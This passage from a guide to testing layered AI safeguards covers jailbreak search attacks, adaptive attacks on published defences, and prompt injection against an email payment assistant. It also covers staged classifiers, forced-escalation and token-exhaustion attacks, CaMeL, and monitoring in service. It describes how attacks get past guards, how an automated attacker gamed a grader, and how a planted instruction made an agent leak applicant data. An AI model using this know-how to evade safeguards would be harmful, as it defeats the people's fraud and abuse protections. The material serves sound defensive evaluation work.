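With the guard model in place, the attack succeeded too rarely to test the prediction. Without the guard model, the stack let more attacks through than predicted on both models.

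Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between layers, but luck could explain much of it. With no defence, the search attack succeeds on 74% of requests, though not always the same ones. Applying the joint miss formula with a φ of 0.62, two undefended runs would both succeed on about 67%:

0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 ≈ 0.67

An evaluator who mistook the two runs for tests of two layers would predict that the pair lets 67% of attacks through. The true figure is 74%, because there are no layers. This 7-point gap is close to the gaps of 7 to 9 points that the researchers found when they attacked four pairs of layers as small stacks. The prediction gets worse with more layers, because combining separate attacks requires the attacker to be lucky once per layer, whereas an attack on the whole stack has to succeed only once.

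The study's history is another reason for caution. Yang compares the judges' correlations with those in an earlier study of a seven-layer stack, but that study is the first version of this one under another title, so the two count as one piece of evidence. The first version's prediction was also too high, not too low as in the revised version. Based on the separate attacks, 19% of attacks were expected to get past the six weaker layers on Vicuna, but the direct attack succeeded on none of the 100 requests. In the revised version, the direct attack succeeded on 57%.

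The researchers had changed several things in between, including the random numbers behind the search and the thresholds of the filters, so the reversal has no single known cause. In the first version, they had set the thresholds on the same harmless requests they used to measure false refusals. When they reset them on other text, the share of attacks that got past the token-anomaly filter rose from 35% to 64%. Whatever caused the reversal, it would have been a serious mistake to treat the first result as proof that the six layers were secure together.

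### False refusals in the running stack

The separate tests also underestimated how often the stack would refuse harmless requests. When each layer ran alone, 60 of the 100 harmless requests were refused by at least one layer. The assembled stack refused 83, including 23 that no layer had refused on its own.

This gap probably arose because the defences interfered with each other. The refusal prompt and the perturbation vote both change what the model writes, and together they produced refusals that neither produced alone. The probes then read the internal activity of a model that was already responding to altered input. Luck in the search can't explain the gap, because the harmless requests involved no search and the figure was the same in all three runs.

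The stack refused 398 of the 400 harmless requests in a larger set, chosen because they resemble harmful ones. Vicuna refused 16% of that set without any layers, so the model itself accounts for some of the refusals.

The guard model alone let through 3% of the search attacks and refused 26% of the 100 harmless requests. Adding six layers changed those figures to 2% and 83%. The drop from 3% to 2% is too small to distinguish from chance.

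### The same layer under another attack

The guard model was the only layer that greatly reduced the search attack's success rate, from 74% to 3%. The attacker model got past the guard 19% of the time, even though it tried only a thirtieth as many prompts as the search. It did worse than the search against every other layer, as its smaller budget would suggest. With no defence it succeeded only 22% of the time, so the guard seems to have stopped few of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The 2% success rate against the assembled stack comes from the search attack, which the guard stops best, so it may underestimate how often the attacker model would succeed.

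Results from other tests vary in the same way. In *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), Llama Guard 3 missed 15% of a curated set of violations but 46% of the prompt injections in AgentDojo, a set of tests for agents that use tools. It blocked about 10% of harmless cases in both, so the higher miss rate didn't come from a more lenient setting. In an extreme case, the likelihood filter on Vicuna blocked all 100 prompts that carried a fixed string of unnatural text and none of the 100 fluent prompts from the search. Miss rates should therefore be reported with the name of the attack, and the assembled stack should be tested against more than one attack.

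### Fixed and adaptive attacks

Much published testing still uses a fixed list of attacks that worked on older systems. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

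Two of the defences try to keep a model on the user's task, one by marking the trusted text and the other by repeating the user's request after the untrusted material. Against these, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Switching from fixed to adaptive attacks raised the success rate from 2% to 96% against a model trained to resist prompt injection. Of four filters that look for injections, the most resistant still let through 71% of adaptive attacks.

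Nasr and colleagues attacked each defence in isolation, so these figures are evidence about test methods more than about stacks. They chose the attack they thought most likely to work in each case, and the defences faced different sets of tasks, so the rates don't rank them. The adaptive attacks also used more computing than the fixed ones, so the gap reflects both adaptation and extra computing. Even so, a gap from 2% to 96% means that a good score against a fixed list of attacks is little evidence of security. The same can happen to a whole stack. One pipeline of safeguards held conventional attacks to a 0% success rate, but attacks aimed at its layers succeeded 71% of the time.

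Fixed lists of attacks are still useful because they are easy to rerun after every update, and a layer that fails on old attacks needs repair before anyone develops new ones.

### What the test attacker knows

Before the test starts, an evaluator has to decide what the test attacker knows about the stack. Someone attacking the email assistant might know only that the company uses AI, or might know every rule and the judge's instructions. The attacker might see only the assistant's replies, or might see the classifier's score for each attempt, which makes it much easier to tell whether a change to the attack helped.

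Nasr and colleagues measured how much knowing about a defence helps an attacker. They tested MELON, which runs the model a second time with a different task and checks whether it tries to take the same actions. Their attack succeeded 76% of the time without any knowledge of MELON and 95% of the time with full knowledge of it. Secrecy therefore helped somewhat, but most attacks succeeded even when MELON was secret.

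They recommend giving human testers details of every defence, following the old security rule that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows its design. The company could test the email assistant twice, once with testers who see only its replies, as an outsider would, and once with testers who also have the layer record and the rules. A large gap between the results would mean that the company relies heavily on secrets a former employee could reveal.

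### How much effort to allow

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power to test whether a defence works, rather than how hard it is to break. They argue that a defence doesn't offer the kind of security that encryption does if a cluster of processors can break it in a day.

One objection is that few criminals will spend a day of computing on a small company's invoices. A company that tested only against attackers willing to do so might discard a filter that would have stopped most of the fraud it receives. Nasr and colleagues partly agree, since they say that filters remain useful against unsophisticated attackers.

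Reporting results by budget avoids having to settle on one attacker. Suppose the company runs 50 separate tests of the email assistant with one method of attack, each lasting until an unauthorised payment goes through or the attacker has sent 1,000 emails. The results might be:

| Emails sent | Tests with an unauthorised payment |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1 of 50 (2%) |
| 100 | 6 of 50 (12%) |
| 1,000 | 21 of 50 (42%) |

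Even if the company blocks a sender after ten suspicious emails, the 2% figure is too optimistic if the attacker can switch addresses, or buy the same assistant and practise on it privately. An attacker who finds a working email can also reuse it on other companies, which spreads the effort of a long search over many victims.

The success rates after 100 and 1,000 emails need to be measured because they can't be reliably calculated from the rate after ten. If every email had the same independent chance of success, the 2% after ten emails would imply 18% after 100 (1 − 0.98¹⁰) and 87% after 1,000 (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰), much higher than the 12% and 42% in the table. Such estimates can also be too low, because attackers learn. Against one defence, Nasr and colleagues' automated attacker did badly at first, then improved abruptly once it had found a few prompts that partly worked. A test that stopped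 before that point would have made the defence look sound.

In the guard model's results, 24 prompts of one kind did more damage than 720 of another, so the number of attempts alone doesn't measure an attacker's strength. The evaluator should therefore publish a separate table for each method of attack and state the money and staff time spent as well as the number of emails. The company would also have to pay for the tokens used, up to 1.7 billion for 50 tests of 1,000 emails at 34,000 tokens per email.

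### When to stop, and who should attack

The evaluator should fix the budget and the number of repeats in advance. Otherwise, they may be tempted to stop when the stack looks good, or to continue only when it looks bad. If no attack succeeds, the test shows only that none was found within the budget, not that none exists. Alotaibi and Ahmed describe their result in these terms after 300 failed attempts against the seven layers on Llama 2. By the rule of three, that result is consistent with a success rate of up to 1%, but this bound applies only to the same search on similar requests.

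When an attack succeeds, the evaluator should replay it several times. Alotaibi and Ahmed reran 700 prompts with settings that should have given identical answers, and 6.3% of the answers changed. A malicious email that works once in 20 replays is still a danger, though a different one from an email that works every time.

Tests should include human attackers as well as automated attacks. Nasr and colleagues held a competition with more than 500 people and $20,000 in prizes. On a selection of the tasks, the human testers beat the defence every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. The comparison favours the humans, because a task counted as beaten if any one of them succeeded, but the search still missed attacks that people could find.

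A small company can't recruit 500 testers, but Nasr and colleagues suggest that developers spend time attacking their own defences, since they often know best where the weaknesses are. Someone who didn't build the stack should also attack it, because the developers may miss mistakes that come from their own assumptions.

### Deciding what counts as a success

Tests of chatbots often use a language model to decide whether an answer is harmful, and such graders make mistakes that favour the defence. Alotaibi and Ahmed's grader gave no verdict on 240 of 8,003 answers, mostly ones where the attack had worked. Counting those as failed attacks would have lowered the search attack's success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for most layers. The grader also changed its verdict on 4.7% of the answers it judged twice. One of the researchers labelled 618 answers, most of them chosen because they were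 hard for the grader to judge, and counted 494 as harmful, while the automated graders counted 402.

An automated attacker can also exploit a grader. In one of Nasr and colleagues' tests, the attacker learned to score highly by repeating a phrase many times, which revealed nothing about the defence. The researchers checked every successful attack by hand.

The main result for the email assistant doesn't require such a grader, because the evaluator can connect the assistant to a dummy bank account and count the payments that reach the account. The evaluator needs to count payments held for an employee to review separately.

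### Harmless controls and separate results

Every test of the assembled stack needs harmless traffic alongside the attacks. The evaluator can run a normal month's emails through the same version of the assistant twice, first without an attack and then during one. The first run gives the ordinary rate of wrongful blocks, which tests of single layers may badly understate. The second shows whether the attack delays or blocks other people's invoices. The evaluator can then switch each kind of attack on and off, as in the eight-condition design, to find which one is responsible.

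The evaluator should report harm, wrongful blocks, delay and cost separately, because safeguards that all reduce harm can differ widely in how much they disrupt safe tasks. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) compares safeguards for AI agents that carry out physical tasks. Every safeguard substantially reduced the success of harmful instructions, but RoboSafe also blocked 91% of safe instructions. With AgentSpec, the agent completed 63.8% of safe tasks, compared with 64.8% with no safeguard.

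The benchmark also ranks the safeguards on a leaderboard, which rescales delay so that the slowest safeguard scores worst and the fastest scores best. A safeguard's delay score can therefore change when a slower product is added, even though its actual delay has not. For the email assistant, the report should give the delay in seconds and the cost in dollars per task, both for ordinary emails and for emails under attack.

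## Choosing layers within a cost and delay budget

A test report can list misses, wrongful blocks, delay and cost, but the company still has to decide how much delay and extra work it will accept to prevent fraud.

### Three ways to protect the payments

Suppose 40 of 1,000 malicious emails led to a fraudulent payment in tests of the email assistant. The company is considering three changes. It could add a second LLM judge, from another provider, to check every action. It could add a rule layer that allows payments only to bank accounts in its supplier records. Or it could remove the assistant's permission to pay, so that the assistant prepares each payment and an employee makes it.

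All the figures below are invented and based on a price of $5 per million tokens. The second judge and the supplier rule catch the same proportions of the remaining misses as a fourth judge and a rule layer did in Yang's study. Yang's panels started without a rule layer, but the assistant already has one, so a real company might gain less from the new rule.

| | Current stack | Second judge | Supplier rule | No payment permission |
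|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent payments per 1,000 malicious emails | 40 | 31 | 5 | 2, by an employee |
| The same when every judge times out | 100 | 100 | 12 or 13 | 5, by an employee |
| Legitimate payments held | 5.9% | 7.8% | 9.6% | 5.9% |
| Average time per task | 25 seconds | 34 seconds | 25 seconds | 25 seconds, plus the wait for an employee |
| Longest time per task | 275 seconds | 305 seconds | 276 seconds | Up to a weekend |
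| Token cost per task | $0.17 | $0.215 | $0.17 | $0.17 |

The longest times apply when every call runs until its timeout, and they exclude the wait for an employee to release a held payment. The overload figures apply when the judges fail open, as in the layer record, so only the classifier and the rules still work. A second judge doesn't help during an overload, because it reads the same email and the same text can slow it down. A second judge that read only the proposed payment and the supplier's record would be more useful.

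The supplier rule holds more legitimate payments than the second judge because it holds the first payment to every new supplier. Removing the permission doesn't end fraud, since an employee can also believe a false invoice. The table assumes that employees stop 95% of the fraudulent payments that reach them.

To compare the options in dollars, suppose one payment request in 1,000 is fraudulent. Holding a legitimate payment costs $10 of staff time, and making a routine payment by hand costs $2. If a successful fraud costs *H*, the supplier rule costs the company this much per 1,000 requests:

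96 held payments × $10 + 1,000 × $0.17 + 0.005 × *H* = $1,130 + 0.005*H*

The same calculation for the other options shows how the best choice depends on the harm:

| Loss from one fraud | Current stack | Second judge | Supplier rule | No payment permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $960 | $1,150 | $1,155 | $2,770 |
| $50,000 | $2,760 | $2,545 | $1,380 | $2,860 |
| $1,000,000 | $40,760 | $31,995 | $6,130 | $4,760 |

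At a loss of $5,000, the current stack is cheapest. The supplier rule becomes cheapest at about $10,600, and removing the permission becomes cheapest at about $543,000. The second judge is never cheapest. If one request in 100 were fraudulent, both changes would happen at about a tenth of those losses.

The figures for large losses depend on very few misses. Five misses in 1,000 tests are consistent with a true miss rate from about 0.16% to 1.2%, so at $1,000,000 the supplier rule might cost between $2,800 and $12,800. Averages are also a poor guide when a single loss could close the company. The company could let the assistant make small payments to known suppliers and leave large ones to an employee, which limits the loss and keeps most of the time saved.

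### Cheap checks first

A company can run a check that needs little computing on everything and a more demanding one only on doubtful cases. Anthropic uses this design to stop its Claude models from helping people with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced an earlier system, whose prototype resisted thousands of hours of attacks but refused too many harmless requests. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that an improved version still increased computing by 23.7% and refused a further 0.38% of harmless requests. The company says its newest system increases computing by about 1%.

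*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest system, in which a probe reads the main model's internal activity during every exchange. The probe needs almost no extra computation because the main model has already done most of the calculation. When the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate classifier reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. In a month-long trial on real traffic from December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal.

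The drop in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% overstates the new design's improvement. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design for comparison, it refused only 0.073% of real traffic, and an intermediate two-stage version refused 0.036%, less than the final system. The evidence that the new design needs less computing is stronger. The final system's checks use 3.5% as much computing as the rebuilt older design's, which is consistent with Anthropic's figure of about 1%.

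The evidence on security is less clear. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the final system, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the older design. If both systems were equally resistant, the final system would still do this well about 15% of the time. All the researchers worked at Anthropic, and the tests covered requests for dangerous knowledge, not planted instructions.

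Staged checking also changes how misses combine. One mistake is enough to let a harmful action through, because the cheap check may fail to escalate it or the costly check may then approve it. If the cheap check fails to escalate a share *m₁* of harmful cases, and the costly check misses a share *m₂* of those it receives, then

miss rate = m₁ + (1 − m₁)m₂

With *m₁* at 2% and *m₂* at 10%, the miss rate is 11.8%. To keep this rate low, developers have to set the cheap check to escalate more cases, which also sends more harmless ones to the expensive check.

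An attacker can take advantage of this by sending material that looks doubtful. Let *c₁* be the cost of the cheap check, *c₂* the cost of the costly one and *e* the share of cases escalated:

average cost = c₁ + e × c₂

In Anthropic's intermediate version, the first check cost about a third as much as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. The average cost was therefore 0.43 times that of the second check, and escalating all traffic would roughly triple it to 1.33 times. With a probe that costs almost nothing and escalates 5.5% of traffic, escalating everything would raise the cost about 18-fold. An attacker who triggers escalation can therefore raise the cost by a larger factor in the cheaper design.

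An attacker can greatly increase the load on the costly check with a small share of the traffic. If a system handles 1,000 requests a minute and escalates 55, 100 more requests that all escalate would almost triple that check's work. Cunningham and colleagues tested attempts to get forbidden answers, not attempts to force escalation, so a company using this design should test forced escalation separately. It also needs to decide what happens when the costly check reaches capacity.

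The email assistant could use a simple version of this design by skipping the judge when it is only opening an attachment. That would save three seconds and 3,000 tokens per task. The company couldn't copy Anthropic's probe if it rented its main model, because providers don't usually let customers read a model's internal activity.

### Limits on reasoning, calls and recursion

Hard limits work even when no layer recognises the attack. SC Media reported that these limits cut a research assistant's run from 500 calls costing $10 to one call costing $0.02 in Forcepoint's simulation of OWASP's runaway tool-call scenario.

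The vendor had preset the price per call and the 500-call stop. The vendor also applied a call budget, a limit on following new leads and a circuit breaker at the same time, so the result doesn't show which of the three were necessary. Stopping after one call may have left the user's question unanswered. A stronger test would also have given both assistants harmless sources and counted the research tasks they finished.

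The simulation does illustrate why recursion needs its own limit. Suppose every search returns five new topics and the assistant looks up each one. After the first search, it makes 5 more, then 25, then 125, then 625:

1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 781 calls

Stopping after two levels of new topics would reduce this to 31 calls. Limiting total calls would also stop the growth, but the assistant might use them all on one poisoned source before reaching the others.

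Counting calls isn't enough if a single call can use a lot of resources. *Preventing multimodal cross domain resource abuse in MCP tools* gives the examples of a dating app's search tool with an enormous search radius and an agent that requests extremely long videos. Each tool therefore needs limits on its inputs, such as a maximum search area or file length.

A token limit lets the company calculate its worst-case cost. Suppose the email assistant may use 100,000 tokens per task, about three times the normal amount. An attacker who sends 200 emails a day could then use up to 20 million tokens daily, costing the company $100. The company should plan for the full $100, since the attack that Zhou and colleagues tested usually used all the tokens it was allowed.

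Limits also stop legitimate work. A supplier's 80-page contract might need more than 100,000 tokens, so the company should look at its largest legitimate tasks before setting the limit, and let an employee approve exceptions. The judge needs its own share of the budget, because otherwise the main model could use all of it before the judge checks the payment. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes a product from the security company Portal26 that slows agents down as they approach their token budget and can pause or stop them when they exceed it. If the slowdown also applied to the judge, the judge could time out.

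### A defence that uses computing itself

*SHIELD* (Sivaroopan, Thilakarathna and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence designed to stop prompts that make a model do excessive work. It checks requests in three stages. A similarity search compares each request with known attacks, a text search looks for fragments of those attacks, and a language model judges any request that neither search has rejected. Only requests that pass all three stages reach the main model.

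The stages take 97, 63 and 1,600 milliseconds. Sivaroopan and colleagues emphasise that catching an attack early avoids the slow stage and cuts the delay about tenfold. But a legitimate request always goes through all three stages:

97 + 63 + 1,600 = 1,760 milliseconds

If 1% of requests were attacks and SHIELD's first stage caught them all, the average delay would fall only to about 1,743 milliseconds. SHIELD therefore saves the most time when a system is under heavy attack, and very little when attacks are rare. Anthropic's newest system instead lets most harmless requests skip the slow check.

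SHIELD detected four kinds of attack with F1 scores between 95% and 100%. The F1 score combines the share of attacks a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are real attacks. On prompts written in fluent language, a filter that looks for improbable text scored only 37%, while SHIELD scored 100%. The improbable-text filter did slightly better than SHIELD on one kind of attack, with 95.8% against 95.3%, although Sivaroopan and colleagues say that SHIELD consistently scored highest.

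A company can't predict how many alarms to expect from an F1 score alone, because the score depends on how common attacks are. Suppose a filter catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate requests. Its F1 score is 99% if half the requests are attacks, but about 17% if only one in 1,000 is an attack. The harmless requests in SHIELD's tests were mostly maths problems, exam questions and programming tasks, so its false alarm rate on business email could be quite different.

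SHIELD also repairs itself when an attack gets through and the main model produces an unusually long answer. An agent tests parts of the prompt on a separate copy of the model to find the part responsible, then adds it to the list of known attacks. If the attack is of a new type, another agent writes and tests new instructions for the language model in the third stage. The reported delays cover only the three stages, not the computing needed for repairs. An attacker who kept inventing new variants could trigger repeated repairs. A legitimate request for a long report might also trigger one, and SHIELD could then learn to block part of an ordinary request.

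Sivaroopan and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could overload the language model in the third stage. They run it separately from the main model and limit the length of its output. If the output reaches the limit, the system can treat the request as suspicious and store it for later inspection. Because this approach fails closed, the company would still have to measure how many legitimate requests the limit stops. The list of known attacks also grows over time, which could slow the first stage.

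### Separate capacity for each user or agent

Limits on each task don't stop many tasks from filling a shared queue. A company can instead give each user or agent its own share of the computing capacity, so that an attack on one doesn't delay the others.

The drawback is that one agent can't use another's idle share. Suppose four agents share the judge from the queueing example, which takes 2 seconds per check and is busy 40% of the time. A check takes about 2.7 seconds on average, including the wait. Now suppose the company divides the same computing into four fixed parts, so that each check takes 8 seconds:

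W = 0.05 × 8² / (2 × 0.6) ≈ 2.7 seconds

The total is then 10.7 seconds, which is four times as long as before and already over the assistant's ten-second limit. But an attack on one agent would leave the other three at 10.7 seconds, whereas the attack that slowed 5% of checks by a factor of 27.6 made everyone wait 230 seconds on average. Guaranteeing each agent a minimum share of capacity and lending out any that is idle avoids most of the everyday delay.

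The trade-off is easier for a company that rents its models and pays by the token, because splitting an allowance between the main model and the judge doesn't slow either down, as long as each share is large enough for a busy day.

Separation by user works badly if attackers can open many accounts. Sivaroopan and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier defence that gave suspected attackers lower priority and smaller token budgets. They add that detecting an attack by one user doesn't stop another from repeating it. With the email assistant, the attacker isn't a user, so cutting the allowance of the employee who received the malicious email would punish the victim. Limiting how much work each outside sender can cause would be fairer, although an attacker can change addresses.

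### Permissions enforced outside the model

The supplier rule works whether or not the main model recognises a fraudulent invoice. CaMeL, a 2025 design, applies the same idea to a whole task by separating the user's instructions from the material the system reads.

A planning model sees the user's request but never the contents of emails or files. It writes a short program listing the steps to take. A second model reads the untrusted emails and files and extracts what the program needs, such as the amount on an invoice, but it can't use tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and can block an action that breaks a rule. An instruction hidden in an invoice therefore can't add a payment to the plan. It could still change the amount or account number that the second model extracts, so the company also needs a rule that takes account numbers only from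 its supplier records.

The planning model must choose its actions before it sees the data, which causes some legitimate tasks to fail. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss on 112 multi-agent industrial tasks. With CaMeL, the share of completed tasks fell by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. In a separate test with planted instructions, CaMeL reduced the attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%.

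Two older models account for most of that improvement. Without CaMeL, the attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time on GPT-4.1 and 24.6% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but never on GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger, adaptive attacks might still work on GPT-5.5. The test therefore doesn't show how much CaMeL protects a company using the newest models, although the lost tasks are easy to measure.

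CaMeL's guarantee also doesn't hold when one agent gives work to another. In one test, a coordinating agent summarised a database of job applicants and passed the summary to an agent that sent messages. Each agent used CaMeL, but the messaging agent treated everything it received as a trusted instruction, including text that an attacker had planted in the database. It emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data between agents separately. No attack then succeeded in their tests, but completion of industrial tasks fell by a further 3.2 points.

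Other designs lose fewer tasks. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ten defences against planted instructions, using attacks that adapted to each one. CaMeL was the most effective overall but lost the most tasks on four of the five models. Progent, which limits the tools an agent may use for a given request, and ROPE, which checks where sensitive values came from, each lost at most 7 points. Some of the same researchers designed ROPE, so an independent test would be useful. DRIFT, which combines a plan with a language model's judgement, lost 18 points on one model and 25 on another.

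The filters PIGuard and ProtectAI, which remove text that looks like an injection, cut the number of completed tasks by a quarter to a half. PIGuard stopped every fixed attack on GPT-4o mini, but 28% of adaptive attacks succeeded.

The choice of layers also depends on how precisely the user states the task. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded most often when the user let outside content determine the action, as in a request to do everything on an online to-do list. Progent and DRIFT often limit such tasks to read-only tools, which stops the attack but may also prevent the assistant from finishing the task. The email assistant is much easier to protect when asked to "pay the March invoice from our printer" than when asked to "deal with my inbox".

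### Changes that require a new test

The results of a joint test apply only to the system as it was on that day. Six kinds of change can make them out of date:

| Change | What could go wrong in the email assistant |
|---|---|
| Model version | The new main model follows planted instructions that the old one ignored |
| Prompt | Longer instructions for the judge leave less room for the attachment |
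| Tool | A new tool brings in text that no layer reads, or sends data out by a route that no rule covers |
| Layer order | The classifier now runs before another tool decodes attachments |
| Timeout | A shorter limit leaves more checks without a verdict |
| Traffic level | Checks wait longer, so a weaker attack can cause timeouts |

Changing the model can change how well the same defence works. Adaptive attacks on PIGuard succeeded 28% of the time when it protected GPT-4o mini but 4.6% when it protected Gemini 2.5 Flash. Anthropic's probe depends on the internal activity of one model, so a new version of that model needs a new probe as well as a new test.

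Traffic is easy to overlook because nobody has to change the software. In the queueing example, slowing 5% of checks by a factor of 6.9 raised the average wait to only 2.8 seconds. If the number of checks doubles, the same attack gives a load of

ρ = 0.4 × 2.59 ≈ 1.04

The queue then keeps growing, so a company that passed the test in a quiet month could fail it in a busy one.

Repeating the whole test after every small change would be too expensive for most companies. Rerunning 300 stored emails through the assembled stack costs about $51 at the invented prices, so the company can afford to do that after every change. It can run the adaptive attacks on a fixed schedule, and also whenever it adds a new model or tool or changes what the assistant is allowed to do.

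### What to monitor in service

The most urgent figure to monitor is the share of checks that end without a verdict, counted separately for each layer and type of action. A rise from 0.1% to 2% for payments could mean an attack, a fault at the provider or more traffic. To tell these apart, the company should keep the same timing logs as in the tests and also record the email examined in each check.

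If the company uses staged checks, it should also set an alert on the share of cases escalated to the expensive stage. It should track tokens and tool calls per task, per sender and per tool, because an average over all tasks can hide one very expensive email. It should keep logging which model answered each call.

Somebody has to be responsible for checking these figures. Jyotika Singh, who wrote up Forcepoint's simulation, told SC Media that security teams rarely watch cloud bills, while finance departments rarely review how agents work. At the email company, the accountant might not see a sudden rise in cost until a month after the attack. An automatic alert to the person who can stop the assistant would be much faster.

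Blocks and timeouts appear in the logs, but a missed fraud looks like any other payment. The company should therefore have an employee check a random sample of completed payments against the suppliers' own records. It can also occasionally send the assistant known fraudulent emails, with payments directed to a dummy account, and record which layer stops each one.
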